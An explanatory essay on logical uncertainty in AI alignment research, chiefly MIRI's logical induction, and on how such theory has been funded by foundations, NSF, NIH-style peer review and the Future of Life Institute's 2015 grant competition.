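# Private and Corporate Funding for Research on Logical Uncertainty in AI Alignment

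## What logical uncertainty is and who might pay to study it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from what one already knows but would take too much time or computation to work out. Mathematicians face it when they believe a conjecture they cannot prove, as does anyone who must run a program to find out what it will do. The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that ordinary probability theory does not allow for it, and philosophers and logicians have returned to the problem since. In the 2010s, it also became a topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their designers intend. Much of the alignment work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and philanthropists paid for a large part of it.

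### A distant digit of pi

The definition of pi determines its digit at decimal position 10^100 (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), but no existing computer could calculate that far. Someone betting on the digit can still reasonably give a 7 a probability of about 1/10, because each of the ten values appears about equally often among the digits computed so far. MIRI's 2016 blog post *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* uses this example to show how a good reasoner should behave when it cannot calculate the answer.

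The 1/10 is a different kind of probability from the 1/2 we give to a coin toss. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, thinking will not help and we have to look at the coin. But if the program computes whether some late digit of pi is even, and we have not had time to calculate it, we can learn more by thinking. A good account of belief should describe how our probabilities ought to change as we think.

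### Why ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1

The trouble comes from coherence, the requirement that probabilities respect the logical relations between statements. A statement and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 1, for example. And a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it:

if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

Let φ be the statement "the digit is a 7". If the digit is a 7, then φ is a truth of arithmetic, and in standard logic every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the inequality, φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the digit is something else, the same argument applies to "the digit is not a 7", so φ must have probability 0, and the sensible answer of 1/10 is wrong in both cases.

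A coherent reasoner therefore has to be logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of its beliefs. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) write that such a reasoner must give probability 1 to the true output of every computation that eventually stops, however long it takes to run.

The problem here comes from coherence, which the bare axioms of probability do not require. One can label two variables "φ" and "not φ" and let them vary independently. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, accepted this correction from a reviewer, but *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) adds that such a distribution is no use for reasoning about logic, since the labels do not make one variable the negation of the other. Some weakened form of coherence is needed, but it is hard to say which. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed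 in 1967 that a reasoner should have to respect an implication only once somebody has proved it. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open what the probabilities should be before there is a proof, which is the whole question in the digit example.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic to cover a language rich enough for science and to have probabilities accessible to a reasoner. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these goals conflict once the language contains arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth has probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, because such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If only provable statements are required to have probability 1, the probabilities can be defined, but a computer still cannot calculate them. *Embedded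 Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in agent foundations (theoretical alignment research on how an ideal reasoner or decision-maker should work), states the general limit that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory.

So a program cannot write down a finished set of coherent probabilities for arithmetic, but it can write down imperfect ones and keep revising them. By the spring of 2016, MIRI's researchers had one method that respected logical relations. For example, it never gave two claims known to exclude each other probabilities that added up to more than 1. They had another method that picked up statistical regularities, such as the 1/10 frequency of each digit in pi. The simple versions of the two methods were incompatible. In September of that year, the researchers released logical induction, which achieves both.

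### Logical induction, step by step

The method treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market where every mathematical statement has its own share. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.30. Each day the reasoner publishes a price for every statement and must buy or sell at that price.

Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction outputs theorems. On day n, one version outputs every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees these theorems as they come out and aims to set good prices long before the proofs appear.

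The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader works out its orders, which may depend on the prices up to and including that day's. Its computing time may grow only as a polynomial in n (as n² or n³ does, but not as 2ⁿ). Programs that meet this limit count as efficient. Without some limit on computing time, a trader could calculate the distant digit and win every bet, and only a logically omniscient reasoner's prices would be safe.

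On any given day, many shares will not have paid out, because nobody has yet proved or refuted the statements behind them. A trader's holdings are therefore valued in every "world", meaning every way of assigning true or false to the statements that is consistent, under simple propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its total holdings, taken over all days and all the worlds still open on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. This means it risks a bounded loss and could gain without bound. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" sold for 50 cents every day, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk only what it spent before the proof was published, and each purchase after that would bring a certain profit of 50 cents.

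The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made a similar argument earlier for the standard rules of probability. They argued that anyone who breaks the rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This test is far too strict for logic, because a bookmaker can beat you just by knowing a theorem that you do not. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the test but allow only bookmakers whose bets can be computed efficiently.

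The definition requires traders' orders to change continuously with prices, which deals with a paradox. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market would have no workable price. When orders change continuously, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

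The proof that logical inductors exist shows how to build one. A program lists all the efficient traders, gives each a budget so that none can run up unlimited debts, and combines their orders into those of one large trader, with less weight for traders further down the list. Each day, the program searches for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit. If the combined trader cannot exploit the market, no trader on the list can.

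### The digit again, as a trade

Suppose the market keeps pricing statements like "this distant digit of pi is a 7" at 0.30, but such statements are true a tenth of the time. A trader sells 100 shares, each on a different digit, and takes in $30. When the digits become known, about ten of them are 7s, so the trader pays out about $10 and keeps about $20. It can then repeat the trade with each following hundred digits.

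In the worst case, all 100 digits are 7s and the trader loses $70. If it sold ever larger batches without waiting for earlier ones to settle, its possible losses would have no limit and it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the published proof avoids this by never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled bets, which limits its losses but not its gains. A logical inductor cannot be exploited this way, so the price must fall. But if it fell to 0.05, a trader could buy 100 shares for $5 and collect about $10. The price must therefore approach 0.10 to rule out both strategies.

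This assumes, as Garrabrant and colleagues state, that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a group of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than a tenth. If such a method existed, a trader would use it and the prices would come to reflect it. Each digit's price eventually leaves 0.10, moving to 0 or 1 once the process of deduction has settled whether the digit is a 7.

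### What the theorem guarantees

A computable logical inductor exists for any process that publishes theorems, and the logical induction criterion alone guarantees several properties. The price of each statement converges. The limiting prices are fully coherent, with 1 for every provable statement, 0 for every refutable one, and a value strictly in between for statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Prices can also become accurate long before proofs are available. If an efficient program can write out a series of provable statements one after another, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if its shortest proof would take vastly longer than n days to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, some of which are incompatible. Their algorithm has twelve of these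 properties, although they built in only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the theorem doesn't specify how long that is. No computable function can give the number of days to wait before the price of a provable statement stays close to 1, because such a function would let a program decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. Accuracy on a particular day is not guaranteed either. Setting every price on day 23 to zero still leaves a logical inductor, because a single bad day gives no trader unlimited profits. Users also can't direct the algorithm at a question they care about, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and its inventors call its running time "abysmal".

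The inventors did not mean it for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run but which describes an ideal that workable methods can imitate. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the short version of the paper, claims only that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts. Anyone who funds work like this is paying for a definition and some theorems, and needs a reason to want them.

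### Why MIRI thought it mattered for safety

MIRI's reason starts from the observation that nearly all practical reasoning is logically uncertain. A system that predicts the consequences of a plan, or the effects of running a piece of software, usually has more relevant knowledge than it has time to work through. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an AI smarter than people would reason this way almost all the time, so its reliability would depend on doing it well. They do not think testing alone can establish that reliability, because a very capable system may find strategies that its designers never imagined and so never tested. The designers also need to understand what problem the system is solving and why its method should solve it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that no satisfactory theory of such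 reasoning existed and that highly reliable artificial reasoners would need a better one.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain the role of theory. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play by searching the tree of possible moves. Nobody can search the full tree, but it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut without first having the idea of the tree.

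Logical uncertainty also arises when an agent reasons about its own choices. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so to compare its options it must work out what would happen if it took a different one, which is logically impossible. For example, when two copies of the same program play against each other, both make the same move, so neither can sensibly hold the other's move fixed while varying its own. Interest in this kind of case has outlasted MIRI's original programme. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, presents logical induction as one way for an AI agent to form graded expectations about what another program will do before it can prove anything about that program's behaviour.

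The main doubt is whether this research will affect the systems people build. If nobody uses the theory to make or check an AI, perfecting it does nothing for safety. Developers train modern AI by adjusting enormous numbers of parameters until its behaviour scores well, rather than deriving it from a theory of ideal reasoning, and the resulting system is hard to interpret. Levine notes that even the engineers who design these systems often cannot understand their reasoning except by reading the text a model produces as it reasons, and that newer models can increasingly reason without that text.

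Soares did not expect practical AI to be based on logic, and he agreed with the sceptics that, by default, people would lack a principled understanding of how early smarter-than-human systems reason. But he thought the sceptics underestimated how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and how easily basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He also argued that a rule of thumb that approximates an unsound ideal will probably be unsound too.

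Both sides expected the leading systems to be trained and opaque, and so far they are. This makes his hope that theory might change the direction of the field look weaker. The argument that opacity is dangerous looks, if anything, stronger. Some later work on heuristic estimators, which are procedures that estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments weaker than proof, tries to bring related ideas to trained networks.

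### Who might pay, and what they would be risking

Some research on logical uncertainty has always been done in universities. Good, Hacking and Putnam were academics, and *Inductive Coherence* lists a university as well as MIRI as the affiliation of two of its four authors. But MIRI chose its problems partly because few others were working on them and because ordinary AI research might never solve them. Soares wrote that such problems are often "an awkward fit for academia", and gave this as part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them. A nonprofit has five main kinds of funding source.

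A science agency, such as the U.S. National Science Foundation, spends public money and relies heavily on other scientists' reviews of written proposals. A foundation spends private wealth, usually through staff who can decide how much weight to give outside experts. The most important foundation here is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. A regranting fund receives money from others and chooses the recipients for them. Individual donors answer to nobody and can give because of an argument or a personal connection. Companies, including AI developers, may pay for outside research because they want to use the results or help the field grow, and they also have commercial interests.

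The form of funding also matters. A project grant is tied to a stated plan, while general support lets an organisation spend as it chooses, which suits research whose next step nobody can foresee. Some funders wait for applicants, and others issue a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that names the topics they want. *Logical Induction* acknowledges a grant from a programme of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The programme's code, FLI-RFP-AI1, contains the usual abbreviation for such a call. Under any of these arrangements, one can ask about a grant's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it.

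People often describe this kind of research as high-risk, and they can mean quite different things by it.

The simplest meaning is that the work may fail, because the researchers may not find the theorem or may find that what they wanted is impossible. Before 2016, for example, one attractive way of assigning probabilities to logical statements turned out to have no computable approximation. A funder can tolerate such failures by backing many projects and expecting a few to succeed.

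Research may also succeed but prove irrelevant. Logical induction is a success as mathematics, but it may do nothing for safety if the doubt about trained systems is right. Funding several projects in the same theory offers little protection, since they would all be irrelevant together. The funder therefore needs a view about how AI will develop.

It may also be hard for anyone to tell how good the work is. When Open Philanthropy asked experts about *Inductive Coherence* in 2016, one called its significance "a matter for debate" and largely subjective, and Soares agreed. A competent mathematician can check a proof, but that does not show whether the theorem was worth proving. Soares found it very difficult to convey the intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems, even in long conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff. He hoped these intuitions would become easier to judge as MIRI built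 up a record of solving such problems or failing to.

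## How conventional grant agencies treat risky proposals

Soares could at least argue MIRI's case to Open Philanthropy in person, whereas an applicant to a science agency usually must do so in writing, to anonymous reviewers. Many scientists are sure that this system penalizes risky ideas. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), Azoulay and Greenblatt note that there was little evidence for this complaint. The existing evidence, including their own, comes mostly from biomedical research and only partly supports the complaint.

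### How a panel decides

The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) describes its usual procedure in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals on AI safety. A programme officer reads each proposal and usually sends it to between three and ten outside experts in the fields it covers. They judge its intellectual merit and likely benefit to society. The officer weighs their advice and recommends that a division director approve or reject the proposal, if possible within six months.

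At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, a panel of scientists scores the applications. The relevant NIH institute then generally funds them in order, starting with the best score, until its money runs out.

NSF asks its reviewers how far a proposal explores "creative, original, or potentially transformative concepts". But it also asks whether the plan is well reasoned and includes a way to assess success, which is hard to answer when a researcher does not yet know what theorems the work will produce.

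Agencies typically rely on the average of reviewers' scores, as Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) explain in *Choose Your Moments*. This contributes to caution because novel ideas are less likely to please every reviewer. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of 10. A solid one gets 7, 7 and 7, an average of 7. A stranger one gets 9, 9 and 2, an average of 6.7, and loses, although a funder hoping for a few great successes might well prefer it. Carson and colleagues asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between proposals and found that their choices departed systematically from the agencies' practice.

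NIH panels also often want a great deal of preliminary evidence before they will back a project, according to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). The paper describes the case of Mario Capecchi, a geneticist who applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. NIH funded the application anyway, and the grant left Capecchi free to put nearly all his effort into the third project. It worked, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques. By his own account, NIH would have ended his funding if strong results had not come in time.

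A theorist has no pilot experiment to show. The nearest equivalent is a partial proof, and finding one may be most of the work.

A panel also needs experts, but a proposal on logical uncertainty could go to logicians, probability theorists, philosophers or computer scientists, and each group might consider the central question part of another field. Researchers also have limited time. The standard NIH project grant, called an R01, typically lasts three to five years before the researcher must compete for renewal, so anyone who takes on a very hard problem needs something to show by then.

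Applicants know this and adapt. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private scheme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Some of the caution therefore arises before any reviewer sees a proposal, so studies of reviewers' scores can't detect it.

### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

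Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) came close to a proper experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They worked with a U.S. medical school to redesign part of a real grant competition for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 researchers to each review 15 proposals chosen at random from 150, which produced 2,130 scores on a 10-point scale. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

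Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty using the standard subject keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. Other things being equal, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little extra novelty raised the scores of more conventional ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they expressed the penalty as a loss of 4.5 percentile points in rank for each standard deviation of novelty.

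The researchers could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so their estimate depends on statistical controls for things like the topic and the author's publication record. They had these controls for only 689 of the 2,130 pairs. Without controls, the penalty shrinks to a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues take it as a sign that they have isolated the effect of novelty that adding further controls hardly changes their main estimate, but they concede that very novel proposals may have been worse bets.

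Their other finding, that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, is much better supported because reviewers were assigned at random. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. If so, an agency without specialists in logical uncertainty might score a proposal on the subject higher than an agency with them would, but its scores would be less informative.

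Azoulay and Greenblatt studied risk, which they distinguish from novelty. Work can be new without being likely to fail, and the reverse. They followed 103,164 cycles of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015 and checked whether NIH renewed each one after open competition. They measured risk in four ways:

- whether the grant's papers included extreme successes and failures;
- whether those papers disrupted earlier work instead of consolidating it;
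- whether the investigator had moved away from his or her previous research;
- whether the work stood apart from what others in the field were studying.

On every measure, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth. The gap was largest for disruptive work, at 11.1 percentage points (a 24% relative drop), and smallest for work that stood apart from the field, at 4.0 points. Azoulay and Greenblatt add in the current version of their abstract that new investigators faced a larger penalty.

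Novelty, however, was associated with higher renewal rates. Selection can explain the apparent conflict with the medical school's results. A panel had already approved every grant in the NIH data once, so any proposals that reviewers had rejected as too strange are missing. For the same reason, Azoulay and Greenblatt think their figures understate the penalty on risk. Their data are observational, and they infer how risky a grant was from what it later produced, so they can't show that risk itself caused the lower renewal rates.

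Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that NIH penalizes risk too heavily. Among the grants it renewed, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, as one would expect if NIH held risky work to a higher standard. Some penalty might still be sensible, because scientists may be too optimistic about their own projects and a public agency has to answer to politicians for its failures.

Panels do detect real differences in quality. Among more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even between applicants with similar records and backgrounds. The reviewers evidently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV. But these figures cover only funded grants, so they don't measure how good the rejected proposals were.

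### Late recognition and longer grants

Even a funder that wants novel research may not recognise it in time. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They called an article novel if its references included a combination of journals that no earlier article had cited, and they gave more weight to combinations of journals with little in common. Only 11% of the articles were novel by this definition.

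Wang and colleagues found that, over 14 years, articles in the top 1% of their field for novelty had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% than comparable articles with no novelty. But in the first three years they were less likely than the others to be among the most cited. They also appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower, and their extra citations came from other fields. An agency that counts citations after two or three years, or consults only people in the author's own discipline, will tend to underrate such work. The study covered only published articles, so its data exclude novel projects that never led to a publication.

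If recognition comes late, longer grants should help. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large nonprofit, funds American biologists, usually for at least two five-year terms. It appoints people instead of approving projects and lets them change direction when an idea fails. The first review is fairly lenient, and if the institute ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years so that the scientist can find other money without closing the laboratory. Gustavo Manso argued in theoretical work that combining little punishment for early failure with rewards for long-term success encourages people to explore.

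Azoulay and colleagues compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same areas who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimate that a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, defined as papers cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment. The increase in both highly cited papers and flops suggests that the scientists took bigger risks, because one would expect fewer flops if the institute had merely picked rising stars.

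This is some of the best evidence in favor of the freedom that general support gives, but it does not come from an experiment. The institute selected its investigators, and matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe. The appointment also brings prestige, and perhaps better-resourced laboratories and stronger students, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the freedom.

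### A second opinion on rejected proposals

Since 2009, NIH has tried to correct for its own caution by offering a Transformative Research Award for unconventional and high-risk projects. By 2016 it was receiving 150 to 300 proposals a year and funding 8 to 12. That October, Open Philanthropy arranged for NIH to email the applicants it had just rejected and invite them to send the foundation the same proposals. Open Philanthropy hoped to find good projects and to test its hunch that high-risk research was underfunded. It received 120 proposals in three weeks.

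Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP* describes how a core team of four then read all the abstracts and dropped about 40% of them. Reviewers spent three to four hours on each proposal they reviewed from the remaining 73, and met for about another 18 hours to debate them. The team narrowed these to ten finalists, asked outside experts about some of them, and chose four, which received $10.8 million in total.

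About 60% of that money went to Arizona State University for a trial of a preventive cancer vaccine in 800 pet dogs. Youngs (2017), a member of the review team, admits in *Our 'Second Chance' Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants* that even at that size the trial was somewhat too small to detect the likely effects. Youngs explains that the foundation funded it as exploratory research because a vaccine that worked could improve health across the world. A review panel could easily have rejected the proposal because of its sample size.

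The foundation's judgements were almost unrelated to NIH's. Of the proposals that passed its first cut, 44% had also passed NIH's. Of its last 15, 40% had. Youngs reports a similar split among the proposals that Open Philanthropy turned down. The foundation and NIH agreed more about the 12 projects that NIH had funded. When the foundation's team rated those projects' public abstracts blind, the average was 3.6 out of 5, and all 12 would have passed the foundation's first cut.

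Youngs thinks the two sets of reviewers disagreed because NIH wanted research that might overturn a paradigm, while Open Philanthropy wanted the largest humanitarian benefit. Finding out who judged better would require comparing how the projects turned out, but neither funder supported most of the proposals NIH rejected.

The exercise gave only weak support to the idea that there was a stock of brilliant rejected proposals. Open Philanthropy funded about 3% of the proposals it received, a rate no higher than NIH's own, although NIH had already removed its favourites from the pool. The reviewers were sure they had passed over some deserving projects but could not agree on which. They were also surprised by how ordinary many of the proposals were, and guessed that applicants had toned down their ideas to get past a panel, which fits the Fast Grants survey. If that is right, a private funder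 will not find the boldest ideas among an agency's rejected proposals, because applicants never submitted them.

The private process was not quick either, taking about 360 days from the launch to the last approval. NIH still runs the award. Under its call posted in June (NIH, 2026), applicants who met the September deadline can expect to start in July 2027 at the earliest.

### How far this applies to theory

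Nearly all of this evidence concerns laboratory and clinical research. Wang and colleagues include every discipline but give no separate result for theoretical computer science. Applying these findings to research on logical uncertainty therefore requires arguing by analogy, and some of the analogies are poor.

One problem is that both Boudreau's and Wang's measures of novelty would class a mathematician's wholly original answer to an old question as conventional if it used familiar keywords and cited the usual journals. They might do better with a paper like *Logical Induction*, which brings ideas from betting markets into logic, but mostly because it mixes subjects.

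A failed trial in dogs uses up millions of dollars, whereas a failed attempt at a theorem mainly uses up somebody's time, so an agency ought to be more relaxed about failure in theoretical work. Howard Hughes terms might do less for a tenured theorist, who already has a secure salary and can change problems at will, than for a biologist with a laboratory to keep open. They might do more for a young theorist without a permanent post.

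The biggest gap concerns the kind of risk studied. Azoulay and Greenblatt use "risk" to mean uncertainty about whether a project will succeed, but the more serious worry about logical induction was that it would prove irrelevant to safety. A study of citations or renewals can't measure how panels would treat that worry. They might ignore it and reward good mathematics, in which case an agency would be a better funder for the theory than its supporters assume. But a panel judging the proposal as safety research would have to consider its relevance to safety.

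The point about averages carries over most easily to theoretical research. It depends only on reviewers disagreeing, and they can disagree about a theorem's importance as easily as about an experiment's.

### Public money for neighbouring theory

Universities also support research on logical uncertainty. Haim Gaifman at Columbia University and Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University have published on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A university post can support such work without a panel's approval, because a theorist mainly needs paid time. More recently, British public funds have paid directly for theoretical alignment research.

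NSF also funds mathematical theory about AI. One $600,000 grant, *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, supports work on the principles that explain when and why large models are so effective. The researchers also hope to overcome the limits of improving models by making them larger. This is basic theory and may not succeed, but it concerns the performance of systems that already work, so a reviewer can see its value without accepting an argument about future AI.

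NSF came closer to MIRI's concerns with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the programme behind the 2023 call. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects. The smaller grants were worth up to $800,000 over three years and the larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. NSF ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and its sister foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, equal to a quarter of the planned budget.

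The foundation gave up most of its control over that money. NSF ran the peer review and made every decision. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read anonymized reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. Applicants for this philanthropic AI safety money therefore had to compete for it through a conventional grant process.

The programme's stated aims leave some room for a theory of logical uncertainty. NSF wanted principles that applied beyond particular problems, and methods for reasoning rigorously about safety under uncertainty. It listed probabilistic and logical techniques among the mathematics it would consider. It was also interested in ways to inspect the internal workings of trained models, since external testing can miss unexpected behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar point about testing. NSF accepted applications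 from nonprofit research organisations as well as universities, so MIRI's nonprofit status need not have ruled it out.

The detailed requirements were much more restrictive. Every proposal had to describe a system with learned components, state in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, and list the assumptions about its surroundings that this safety depended on. It also had to include a plan for checking the method through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual learning systems. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a section on any of these, and applicants for the larger grants had to experiment on a real system.

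*Logical Induction* could hardly have met these conditions, because it has no trained components and its algorithm is too slow to test on anything useful. A proposal about heuristic estimators would have had a better chance. Researchers could have offered to estimate how often a trained network fails on rare inputs and then check the estimates by simulation, and NSF listed resilience to rare, extreme events among the kinds of safety it wanted. But they would have had to promise a working method within three or four years, which would have been hard to do while the basic definitions are still in doubt.

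The first awards show how reviewers applied the criteria. NSF announced 11 projects totaling $10.9 million. Most were about robots, self-driving vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The projects dealt mainly with uncertainty about the world, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or data unlike the system's training data. None of the project summaries mentions uncertainty about the result of a calculation.

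This emphasis was there from the start. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop linked to the programme, names autonomous systems and robotics as the catalyst for it. The report explains that safety is easier to define for a car than for a chatbot, because what counts as safe in a conversation depends on the context. A programme that demands precise safety guarantees will therefore attract people who study cars. Even in a project titled *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, researchers in Nebraska and Georgia proposed to check their methods on small self-driving vehicles.

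The project nearest to alignment theory was Harvard's *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*. Its researchers sought mathematically rigorous ways to deploy systems like ChatGPT, with theoretical assurances that the systems would not stray from their intended behaviour. So an NSF panel was willing to fund theory about long-term AI safety when the applicants tied it to systems already in use.

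The programme did not last long enough to become a steady source of money. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois used their grant to study the safety of language models. They call this a long-term topic in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* and say they plan to ask NSF for further support. The programme's last scheduled deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

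## The Future of Life Institute's grant competition of 2015

The Future of Life Institute held the first open grant competition for AI safety in 2015, eight years before NSF issued its call on safe learning systems. That January, the institute organised a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk then promised $10 million. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the researchers' agreement had persuaded him.

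The institute set aside about $6 million of this for a first round and gave applicants less than six weeks to send in short initial proposals. Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015) reported about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July, the institute announced 37 winning teams, about one in eight applicants, which were to share about $7 million over three years. The institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total at $6.5 million.

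The round grew because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Its staff and Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones unfunded. In May, they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. In late June, they attended the panel's final meeting and chose an amount that would fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

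Amodei also sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and ten advanced. Open Philanthropy believes these ten would not have advanced without him, and four eventually won grants. The foundation therefore influenced which projects won as well as how many.

The arrangement was awkward because the institute was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also supplying the information the foundation would use to decide. Early on, the institute gave Open Philanthropy an estimate, based on a poll of its reviewers, of how many high-quality proposals it had received. Open Philanthropy then read the proposals and liked them overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than it had expected from the estimate.

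### How the rules shaped the choice

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) promised confidential peer review "similar to that employed by all major U.S. scientific funding agencies". Outside experts would assess the full proposals, and a panel of scientists would rank them. The organisers wanted the most benefit per dollar, and they described their criterion as the likelihood of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding. A project that was unlikely to succeed could therefore win a grant if its payoff was large enough.

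Other criteria favoured safer work. Reviewers were to consider whether the research was feasible in the time available, and the organisers advised applicants to state what they would produce after each year. A review committee would decide annually whether to continue, increase, reduce or end each grant. In practice, a three-year award was a series of one-year grants, unlike the Howard Hughes institute's five-year terms. Open Philanthropy concluded that real multi-year grants would have made planning and hiring easier.

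Under the terms of Musk's gift, the institute had to pay out $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount each year, for one, two or three years. If the panel had committed $2 million for the first year, including $500,000 for one-year projects, it would have committed only $1.5 million for each of the next two years, leaving $1 million of the $6 million unspent. The rule therefore put short projects at a disadvantage, however good they were. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, so it could pay for some of them. Its staff also helped to spread other budgets over a longer period.

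The institute capped overheads, which universities charge for things like buildings and administration, at 15% of a grant. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate a lower rate with their employers.

The organisers had also said they expected project grants of $100,000 to $500,000. After the first round, on expert reviewers' advice, they told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. This let the institute support more teams, but with less money each. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

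Some applicants from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, though Open Philanthropy considered their proposals strong. It also thought that deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners, with exceptions such as Fuxin Li's project on why image-recognition networks fail. Open Philanthropy tentatively suggested that researchers with better options may have given up because a full proposal took a lot of work for a small grant. It had heard this complaint from several applicants who stayed in, but never got to ask the ones who left.

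If the explanation is right, the pressure on budgets would have helped theorists, who mainly need paid time.

### Two awards for theory

The awards closest to logical uncertainty went to Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, for $250,000, and Ramana Kumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, for $36,750.

Their subjects were already in the institute's guidance to applicants. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) included the problem that Kumar proposed to study among its long-term topics. A longer list of topics, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, credits MIRI's technical agenda as one of its sources, so MIRI had helped to define the subject of the competition before entering it.

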